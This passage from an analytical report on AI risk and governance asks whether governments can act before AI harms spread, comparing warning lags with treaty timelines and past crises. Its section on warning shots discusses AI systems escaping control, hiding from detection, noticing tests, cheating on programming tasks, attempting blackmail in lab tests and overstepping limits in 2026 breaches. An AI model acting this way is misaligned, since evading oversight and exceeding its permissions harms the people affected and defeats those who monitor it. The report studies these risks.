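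Progress may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published its assessment on 5 November (quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores alone give a factor of 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research (about 80%, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but wasn't confident that it had looked in the right places.

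The assessment covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that publishing it would have given competitors a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be true, but outsiders still have to trust METR on much of the assessment. The staff surveys are weak evidence. Employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the employees were exaggerating or something other than their own work was slowing research.

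Faster progress by the leading developer doesn't necessarily shorten the lag before open models catch up, and it lengthens the lag if competitors keep to their old pace. But the leader still reaches each dangerous capability sooner. Suppose a capability was two years away at the old pace, and open models would follow six months later. It would be widely available after 30 months. If the pace doubles and the lag stays the same, that falls to 18 months.

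### When there is no buffer

The measured lags start when a model is released, but companies have their best models for some time before that. METR's assessment covered three internal Anthropic models that were better than anything the public had seen, which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. The months a model spends inside a company are part of the buffer, but only the company and those it tells can use them. If the model does harm during that time, the victims have no buffer, as in the Medicare breach.

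The time left to respond also shrinks while harm goes unnoticed. If the Medicare agent had been doing damage that became irreversible after 30 days, those 30 days could have passed before anybody noticed.

Capabilities can go unnoticed too. Toner worries that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Anyone who had downloaded one could then use the technique. AISI says it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

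Sometimes a warning reaches attackers and defenders at the same time. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before they send the update to users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and that each attack needed only one click from the user. An attacker could start before the update reached users. Even after an update is available, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot, as Papadatos, a critic of open releases, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

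The first event may itself cause widespread harm. If a group made a contagious pathogen and released it successfully at the first attempt, there would be no smaller outbreak beforehand to serve as a warning. Doctors might detect the disease quickly without learning that AI had played a part. For this kind of harm, tests of what models can do are likely to be the only early warning.

### Would an uncontrolled superintelligence give any warning?

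Toner says her argument about buffers doesn't apply to AI that escapes human control. The extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a system would kill everyone. The book's website discusses whether a warning shot would come first, meaning an event short of global catastrophe that makes the larger risk plain.

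If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* says that there may be a warning shot, but not from the superintelligence itself. An AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive and learn from would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and they might learn the wrong lesson. For example, after an attack with an AI-designed pathogen, companies could say that the world needed better AI for defence, and speed up development.

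According to the site, danger also probably would not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. It might occasionally try to escape from a test and fail. The next model would try a little harder, and by then people would be used to such attempts. Developers also couldn't easily learn from the failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to particular wires and materials. AI developers can't do the same because they train their models without designing the parts.

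One reply is that weaker systems would fail visibly first. To escape permanently, an AI would have to be skilled at hacking, obtaining money and computers, and hiding, and it would have to judge correctly when it was ready. Systems that fell just short would get caught. If 20 such systems each made one attempt and people had a 30% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. The breaches of 2026 are consistent with this, since people eventually caught the agents involved.

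But the calculation assumes that the 20 attempts are independent. Twenty copies of one model would be about equally good at hiding, so people might catch most of them or none. And an AI that understood the consequences of being caught might not make an early attempt.

How much warning people get therefore depends largely on how long AI systems are capable enough to try something serious but not capable enough to get away with it. If that stage lasts for several years and many models, there will probably be plenty of visible failures, but if it begins and ends while developers are training one unreleased model, there may be none. The faster AI research goes, the shorter that stage will be, so METR's finding about Anthropic is relevant here too.

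Both sides agree that existing models have shown warning signs. The site itself lists cheating on programming tasks and attempted blackmail in laboratory tests. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can judge from such failures how close the dangerous level is, and on this the pessimists have the better argument. The 2026 breaches show that agents overstep their limits, but they don't show when an agent will be able to do so without getting caught. The breaches are still useful, because people can improve their monitoring after catching a clumsy agent, and the improved monitoring may catch a more careful one.

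### Estimates of the harm window

Only a few of the figures for W were measured, and the one for a pathogen is calculated from an assumed doubling time. If cases double every five days, one case becomes about a thousand after 7 weeks and about a million after 14. An outbreak would probably grow beyond control sometime between those two points, but a slower disease would leave more time.

| Type of harm | Adaptation buffer | Harm window, W |
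|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring or medical software | No clear capability to watch for | 6 to 24 months (assumed) |
| Abusive images from a public chatbot | None once the product is public (observed with Grok) | Hours to days (rate of images measured, threshold for "widespread" assumed) |
| AI-assisted attacks on a software flaw | 4 to 7 months (measured, as the lag in hacking ability) | About 2 days for most of the 24 firewalls in October's PHP attacks (measured); days to weeks for attacks on a large scale (assumed) |
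| Break-in by an unreleased agent | None for the victim (observed) | Up to 3 days at Hugging Face (measured); hours to weeks for many victims (assumed) |
| Pathogen made with AI help | A year or more, if it began in 2025 (assumed) | 7 to 14 weeks (assumed) |
| Automated systems reacting to each other | None (assumed) | Minutes in the Flash Crash (measured); seconds to minutes for connected AI systems (assumed) |
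| Accident taken for an attack | None (assumed) | Minutes to days (assumed) |
| Uncontrolled superintelligence | From none to several years of visible failures (assumed) | Possibly zero (assumed) |

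## How long does international cooperation take to form?

Harm from AI could take anywhere from seconds to two years to become widespread, depending on the kind. A new treaty nearly always takes longer than that to come into force. The Mine Ban Treaty, one of the fastest, took effect about 29 months after talks started, and the Law of the Sea Convention took 21 years.

Governments that want binding rules go through roughly seven stages:

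- shared recognition, when enough governments accept that they have a problem they can't solve alone
- convening, when somebody they trust invites them and they settle who takes part and what the talks are about
- negotiation of a text
- signature, by which a government shows that it intends to join but doesn't yet take on the treaty's duties
- entry into force, the date on which the treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it, usually after a set number have done so
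- national implementation, when states pass laws, set up agencies and find the money
- checking of compliance, when somebody finds out whether states are keeping their promises

On AI, most governments have reached the first stage. In the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But these leaders may be worried about different things. And 111 of the countries at the UN's first worldwide talks on governing AI, held in July, had never discussed AI with others before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

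### How long earlier treaties took

| Treaty | Start of talks | Years to opening for signature | Ratifications needed | Further years to entry into force | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | 2.9 | 43 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | December 1973 | 9.0 | 60 | 11.9 | 21.0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 12.8 | 65 | 4.3 | 17.1 |
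| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996 | 1.2 | 40 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | April 1997 | 4.6 | 5 | 2.6 | 7.2 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, would seem to have taken longer to form if the count began with Ireland's first proposal in 1958 instead of the first American draft.

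The number of ratifications a treaty needs explains little about how long it takes to enter into force. The Budapest Convention needed only five but took more than twice as long as the Mine Ban Treaty, which needed 40. How far the governments already agreed mattered much more. About 160 states negotiated the Law of the Sea as a single package, covering issues from fishing zones to mining on the ocean floor, so no government could accept only the parts it liked. Most rich countries disliked the mining rules and stayed out until a further agreement changed them in 1994.

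Canada did the opposite with landmines. In October 1996 it invited governments that already wanted a ban to come back and sign one by the end of the following year. They did so in 14 months, which The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, gives as an example of unusually quick diplomacy. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A quick AI treaty among willing countries could also leave out the countries that matter most. Based on 2024 figures, a treaty without the United States and China would cover the makers of only about one in nine notable models.

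The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more hopeful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together in under three years, during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Rivals can evidently agree quickly when a rule mainly restrains other countries, but an AI treaty would have to restrain the United States and China themselves.

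Five treaties are a small sample, but the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) compiled a longer list. The 21 agreements on it that are not mainly about intellectual property took a mean of 3.42 years and a median of 1.86 years from agreement to entry into force. The mean is higher because a few treaties took much longer than the rest, but one of them, the Mine Ban Treaty, appears slow only because KEI lists it as entering into force in 2009 instead of 1999. KEI also lists the Budapest Convention as entering into force in January 2004 instead of July. Correcting both dates lowers the mean to about 2.9 years and the median to 1.81.

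Those averages cover only 19 agreements, because two rows have no duration. One, a convention on choice of court agreements, was not yet in force when KEI drew up the list and took more than ten years to enter into force. Including both brings the mean back up to 3.2 years and the median to 1.86.

The list is also far from a random sample. It leaves out the Law of the Sea and the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. An average of completed treaties also can't include the ones that never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force after 30 years, because 44 named states have to ratify it and several haven't.

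KEI's figures also start only when negotiators have finished, which can leave out most of the delay. The Option Space dates the UN proposal for the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how treaties work, to 1949. Governments agreed the text in 1969, and KEI correctly reports that it entered into force in January 1980, 31 years after the proposal. The Option Space puts the total at 20 years because it gives 1969 as the year of entry into force.

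### The first binding treaty on AI

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has produced the only binding international treaty devoted to AI. It held a conference on the subject in February 2019, the month in which OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traces what happened next:

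- **July 2019:** The organisation made AI regulation a priority.
- **December 2020:** A committee published a feasibility study in favour of a binding treaty.
- **April 2022:** The negotiating committee held its first full meeting.
- **March 2024:** Negotiators finished the text.
- **5 September 2024:** The convention opened for signature.

The negotiation took about two years, but little happened for much of the first year. The EU was still arguing over its own AI Act and didn't want a treaty that contradicted it. European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until member states gave them a mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began only in spring 2023. The American negotiators had a similar problem, because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI and they could not promise anything US law didn't allow. International talks can easily end up waiting for national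 legislation, even though some people want international rules because national legislation is slow.

Governments negotiated the convention in about a year, without China's participation. They saved time by keeping companies and civil society groups out of the drafting group, and avoided some of the hardest disputes by narrowing the convention's scope. The EU wanted it to cover private companies by default. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working for them, and largely got its way, so each country chooses how to apply the convention to other companies. The United States also wanted to include national security, but the EU would not agree, so the convention leaves it out.

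The convention still isn't in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 other signatories, none of which had ratified it (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) has no entry for the convention in November.

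The convention has already taken 27 months since opening for signature, longer than the median of about 22 months for agreements in KEI's list. Its entry into force would do little about the most capable models. The United States signed in 2024, but even if it ratified, it could decide for itself how to deal with the risks from its own AI companies. The convention may do more for people when a government agency uses an algorithm to make a decision about them, because it gives them a right to information and a way to challenge the decision.

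### Declarations are quicker because they bind nobody

Governments can complete a declaration on the day they sign it, because no parliament has to ratify it. But a declaration only records what they intend, so nobody can enforce it. A state that breaks a treaty, however, breaks international law, and an injured state can demand that it stop and repair the damage.

Since 2023 governments have mostly cooperated on AI through declarations. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the United States and China both called for closer collaboration, and nearly 30 governments agreed to set up a scientific network, according to The Logic. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration was not binding. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that 61 countries signed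 it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesperson said the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to The Standard.

Three initiatives from November 2026 are more ambitious.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security took less than five months to form. It dates from 9 November and followed contacts between political leaders and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting but were not on that day's list. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state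 and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of test results that are safe to publish, and better early warning of serious incidents. They will also look into a special mechanism for international cooperation. Developers are to set up ways of interrupting their models, and governments are to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Clarifying liability would help the patients in Southeast Asia who don't know whether they could recover anything from an American developer, but governments have so far only promised to do it.

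Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the content but said that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about companies that find a promise expensive to keep. A declaration can still save time later if it gives governments a shared test method or a list of contacts.

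On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wants it to include common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't implement these measures alone. The call itself asks governments to "begin discussions", but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year. A year would be enough for a statement of principles, but a binding treaty in that time would be faster than even the Mine Ban Treaty, which covered a narrower subject and was negotiated without the governments that disagreed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to keep pressing governments to act.

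Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. Its core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would also cover openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and public benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Burnham hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will agree to it in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He also admitted that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

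The G20 includes both the United States and China. But its leaders work by consensus, and President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Unless he changes his mind, Britain will have to choose between a weak text and one the American government doesn't support. A G20 compact would normally be another declaration, so binding duties would still need a treaty or national laws.

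Some leaders want to set conditions for market access instead. Macron argued in Barbados that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the right to cut off a foreign model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Either could work without a treaty, since a country can set conditions for whoever sells to it. But Barbados has much less leverage than the EU, because an AI company could do without its 280,000 or so customers.

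### Checking compliance takes time to prepare

Governments will accept burdensome limits only if they can tell whether their rivals are keeping to them too. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version of the same sentence leaves it out.

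Verification adds time because negotiators have to define what counts as a breach, and somebody then has to recruit inspectors, give them equipment and agree on where they may go. The best published figures for how long this takes come from arms control:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its original members 180 days after entry into force to start negotiating inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and another 18 months to bring the inspection agreement into force. That is about two years. North Korea, which joined in 1985, took more than six.
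- The Chemical Weapons Convention could not enter into force until two years after it opened for signature, however quickly states ratified it. A preparatory commission used the time to write procedures and train inspectors. In the end it had more than four years.
- A treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet missiles of intermediate range. Inspections began within seven months of signature, but missiles are large and easy to count, and both sides had been watching each other's by satellite for decades.

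AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors could count advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. But inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, and companies and armies are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read their code to find out which. A model's weights are even harder to track because they fit on a few hard disks.

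Even an honest government would have trouble with a treaty that required developers to show that a model was safe, because showing that would require a reliable test. Britain's AISI told Burnham that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Models are also increasingly able to detect when they are being tested. So two years seems optimistic for an AI treaty that limits what developers may build, though a duty to report incidents would need far less preparation.

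Governments can start preparing verification without waiting for a treaty. The organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty has built more than 300 of its 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories, and they have detected North Korea's tests even though the treaty isn't in force. If preparing verification takes two years and the treaty takes three, doing both at once saves two years.

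### One central institution or many smaller ones

Guterres and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both called for an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be premature in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They prefer a network of governments, standards bodies, safety institutes and experts, each working on the part it knows best. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and can route traffic around a failure. In such a network, several groups can work at the same time, and if one fails, the others continue.

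The network is quicker to start, because much of it exists already. The IAEA, by contrast, came into being in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953. A network can also avoid the deadlock that comes from having every country negotiate together. As Kerry and colleagues say, like-minded countries can cooperate most deeply, and wider groups have less common ground.

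But limiting the network to friendly countries is also its main weakness. Members can share test results and warn each other about incidents, which shortens the detection and notification parts of the response time, R, but they can't inspect a rival outside the group. Neither the United States nor China would let the other's officials into its data centres, though both might accept inspectors from a neutral body. An existing institution can also turn agreement into law quickly once governments want it, as the IAEA did with two conventions after Chernobyl. The internet is an awkward model for safety too, since Kerry and colleagues concede that engineers had to add security to it afterwards.

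A network seems better than a central body for testing methods, incident reports and technical standards, where starting late does more harm than duplicating some work. Limits on what the strongest developers may do would eventually need a central body, though it could be small and only carry out inspections.

### A framework first, or everything at once

Governments also have to decide how much to put into the first treaty. A framework convention sets out principles, establishes a secretariat and regular meetings, and leaves the demanding rules to later agreements called protocols. A full treaty includes those rules from the start.

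Framework conventions enter into force quickly because they require little of governments. In KEI's list, the UN climate convention took 1.86 years to enter into force and the tobacco convention took 1.77. Their later protocols took much longer. Industrial countries first had binding limits on greenhouse gases in February 2005, when the Kyoto Protocol entered into force, almost 13 years after governments adopted the climate convention. The protocol against tobacco smuggling entered into force in 2018, 15 years after the tobacco convention was adopted. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was faster, entering into force less than four years after its parent convention was adopted.

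The Chemical Weapons Convention, a full treaty, banned a whole class of weapons and set detailed inspection rules. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared, 43 years after the talks began and 16 years after the original deadline for destruction.

The technical limits in a full AI treaty could also become obsolete before the treaty took effect. Suppose negotiators capped the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years of negotiation and ratification, developers could use the permitted amount to achieve what would have required 27 (3³) times as much at the start. A framework with a technical annex would cope better if a committee could change the annex without asking every parliament again. In shipping, amendments to the main technical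 rules of the convention on safety at sea already take effect on a set date unless enough governments object.

The danger is that governments will agree on a framework treaty and go no further. They can point to the treaty and hold a conference every year while putting off the expensive measures, as they did with climate change.

### Two clocks

While governments negotiate, developers keep releasing better models. If some measure of capability doubles every d months, then over a process that lasts L months it grows by a factor of

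2^(L/d)

METR's time horizon for AI agents doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and more recently about every four. If a treaty takes one year to negotiate, as Guterres hopes, and then 22 months to enter into force, the median in KEI's list, the whole process lasts about three years. In 36 months, the time horizon would double nine times at the recent rate, growing 512-fold, or about 5.1 times at the earlier rate, growing about 35-fold.

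| Process | Months | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, from Évian to signature | 5 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Manchester Compact, from proposal to planned agreement | 12 | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Mine Ban Treaty, from first talks to entry into force | 29 | 152 times | 18 times |
| A fairly quick AI treaty (assumed) | 36 | 512 times | 35 times |
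| Council of Europe convention, from April 2022 to now, not in force | 56 | 16,384 times | 256 times |
| The quick AI treaty, then two years to prepare inspections (assumed) | 60 | 32,768 times | 380 times |

The difference between the two rates grows very large over several years, so the larger numbers are not forecasts. For comparison, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, around the time serious talks on the Council of Europe convention began, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, three months before the convention's first ratification. The time horizon therefore grew by a factor of 180 in 35 months, or doubled every 4.7 months. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so the true factor could be anything from 75 to 990.

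Applied to a 12-hour horizon, a factor of 512 would mean tasks that take an expert about three years of full-time work, and a factor of 35 would mean tasks that take about ten weeks. These factors measure growth in task length, not in danger. In either case, negotiators who began with today's models in mind would finish with rules that had to cover models nobody had seen when the talks started.

For AI-assisted hacking, the adaptation buffer is about 4 to 7 months, and the harm window, W, adds a few days or weeks. The Paris Call came together in that time, but it isn't binding. Even the Mine Ban Treaty took at least six months longer than that to negotiate, not counting ratification. For a pathogen made with AI help, defenders might have a year or more of warning, followed by a harm window of 7 to 14 weeks. A treaty negotiated after the outbreak began would come far too late for that outbreak,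 though it might help with the next one.

Biased hiring or medical software leaves the most time to respond, between 6 and 24 months before the harm is widespread, but a country can mostly deal with that by itself. The harms that need many governments to act together tend to spread too fast for a treaty that starts from nothing.

This objection is weaker against talks that start before the harm. If governments began in early 2027 and took three years, they would finish in 2030, in time for any harm that starts after that. The content of the agreement would then matter a great deal, because a ceiling on computing power would need constant revision, while a duty to warn another country within a day that an AI agent has broken into its systems would be as useful after nine doublings as before the first.

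## Does a crisis make governments cooperate faster?

Most treaties take years, but governments adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Some people therefore expect a serious AI disaster to produce the international rules that years of summits have not.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London think tank Chatham House, makes the most detailed case that a crisis could speed up cooperation. It argues that rapid progress may only become possible after an AI crisis, because the deadlock comes from incentives that better summits won't change. The United States has no reason to let other countries constrain its AI industry, China can't accept inspections that expose its models' weights, and most other governments care more about access to AI than about restraining it.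 A crisis could make doing nothing worse for governments than cooperating. Governments would have to decide quickly, and those who usually block agreements would find it harder to do so.

Although they don't want a crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues think crises often produce rules, though not reliably good ones, and that governments which have prepared will get to write them. The opportunity passes because attention moves on and the old interests regroup.

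Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". His examples include the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, so a crisis can be important without making governments act quickly. Smaller agreements don't always need a crisis. Governments signed treaties on Antarctica in 1959 and on outer space in 1967 without a disaster in either place.

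### What governments did after eight crises

| Crisis | Start | Main international result | Time to agreement | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | No treaty | – | – |
| Ozone hole | May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 43 months |
| Chernobyl | April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | 6 and 10 months |
| SARS | March 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations | 26 months | 51 months |
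| Financial crisis | September 2008 | Basel III bank rules, which are not a treaty | 27 months | Phased in from 2013 |
| Fukushima | March 2011 | Non-binding action plan | 6 months | – |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | No new agreement | – | – |
| COVID-19 | January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 64 months | Not in force |

A nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States reformed its regulator, and American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments sent observers and changed their own training and emergency plans. These changes didn't need a treaty, because the harm was contained and the United States could fix the failings in its own regulation that the accident had exposed. The accident did lead the International Atomic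 Energy Agency (IAEA) to publish voluntary guidelines, in 1984 and 1985, on how countries should help and warn one another after a nuclear accident.

Those guidelines were ready when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Radioactive fallout spread across much of Europe, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Nothing in international law had obliged it to warn its neighbours. According to the IAEA, governments adopted the Early Notification Convention on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October. It requires a state to report the time, place and nature of any accident whose radiation may affect another country. The second convention, on assistance, entered into force in February 1987, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

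This is the best precedent for fast cooperation, but the two conventions mostly concern what governments do after an accident. Governments didn't adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion. They agreed quickly on a duty to notify other countries of an accident because it required very little of them. The 2011 Fukushima accident, in which three reactors melted down, had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments produced only a non-binding action plan in response.

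The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987, 28 months after the hole became public.

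The ozone hole's effect on international cooperation is sometimes overstated. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol's parent treaty, in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the hole. They had also already agreed to work towards a protocol on CFCs, so the discovery added urgency to talks that would have happened anyway. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) nevertheless lists the convention among the hole's results.

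SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, also sped up work that governments had already begun. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had asked for a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995, but it was still unfinished when SARS spread to several continents in 2003. Health authorities contained the outbreak within about four months, and WHO's members adopted the new, binding regulations in 2005.

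COVID-19 was a far larger crisis, with over 7 million officially counted deaths and perhaps 19 to 36 million estimated excess deaths, but agreement took much longer. Governments waited until December 2021 to start negotiating a treaty and adopted it in May 2025. They postponed signature until they could settle how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. The United States did not take part. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts, and governments that put their own vaccine supplies first.

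The financial crisis of 2008 is their main success story. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, the leaders of the G20 met in November, and by the following April they had created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the whole system. New international rules on how much capital banks must hold, known as Basel III, came out in December 2010. Wilkinson and colleagues give four reasons for the speed:

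- All the major economies were suffering at once.
- Experts understood how the trouble was spreading.
- Central banks and finance ministries already had ways of working together.
- Those institutions had emergency powers.

The regulators also avoided the slowest step, ratification, because neither the Board nor Basel III rests on a treaty. Each country wrote the rules into its own law. But poorer countries, which had suffered from a crisis they did not cause, had little say in the rules.

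WannaCry, malicious software that locked files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack also clarified which targets states should leave alone. That seems overstated, because UN experts had already written the relevant norms in 2015, and the next round of UN talks on the subject collapsed in June 2017. Wilkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that WannaCry produced minimal international governance.

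Of Chernobyl, the ozone hole, SARS and COVID-19, only Chernobyl led to a binding treaty within a year. The Mine Ban Treaty, which no single disaster prompted, took 14 months to negotiate, less time than the agreements that followed the other three crises. A crisis can speed governments up, but governments that already agree may be just as fast without one.

A pathogen made with AI help might be out of control within 7 to 14 weeks, so even five months would be too slow.

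### Why some crises lead to agreements

People often explain such cases with a model by the political scientist John Kingdon, although he developed it by studying the US government. In his model, a major policy change needs three things at once: a problem that politicians can't ignore, a workable solution, and favourable politics. Each develops largely on its own. Experts may work on a solution for years while nobody in power cares about the problem, and a disaster may strike before anyone has a solution ready. When all three come together, a short "policy window" opens, and somebody has to use it before it closes. Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs".

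A crisis provides the first of these and sometimes helps with the third, but rarely provides a solution. In the ozone case, the UN Environment Programme had been preparing a treaty for years. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The Reagan administration disliked regulation but came to support a strong treaty, and George Shultz, the secretary of state, pushed for it from inside. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN programme, worked out the compromises. If the hole had appeared in 1975, these people would have had much less to work with.

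The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave governments a smaller opportunity to cooperate, though there had been no disaster. It reached about 100 million users in two months, and politicians who had never thought about AI began to. Within a year Britain had held the Bletchley summit, and Britain and the United States had announced safety institutes. But nobody had a draft treaty ready, the major powers had not agreed on what one should do, and the summit ended with a declaration. Chesterman notes that by 2025 both institutes had new names and the summit in Paris was about AI "action" instead of safety.

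Five conditions seem to separate the crises that led to agreements from those that didn't: an existing institution that could organise the talks, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready-to-use solution. Wilkinson and colleagues give a similar list but require the harm to affect all the major powers equally. Chernobyl doesn't fit that requirement, because the fallout hardly affected the United States and governments still agreed to the conventions.

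This checklist is reasonable, but eight famous crises can't prove it right. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and eight cases cover at most eight of them. The list also comes from the cases it is supposed to explain, so we should expect it to fit them. Some of the conditions are also hard to judge without knowing the outcome. For example, if the Soviet Union had refused to sign in 1986, historians would now say that the Cold War made agreement impossible.

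The conditions probably make agreement more likely, but none guarantees it, and a clear cause may not be necessary. WHO was a well-established institution in 2020, but that didn't produce a quick agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, and the most convincing measurements came out two weeks later.

### Would an AI crisis meet these conditions?

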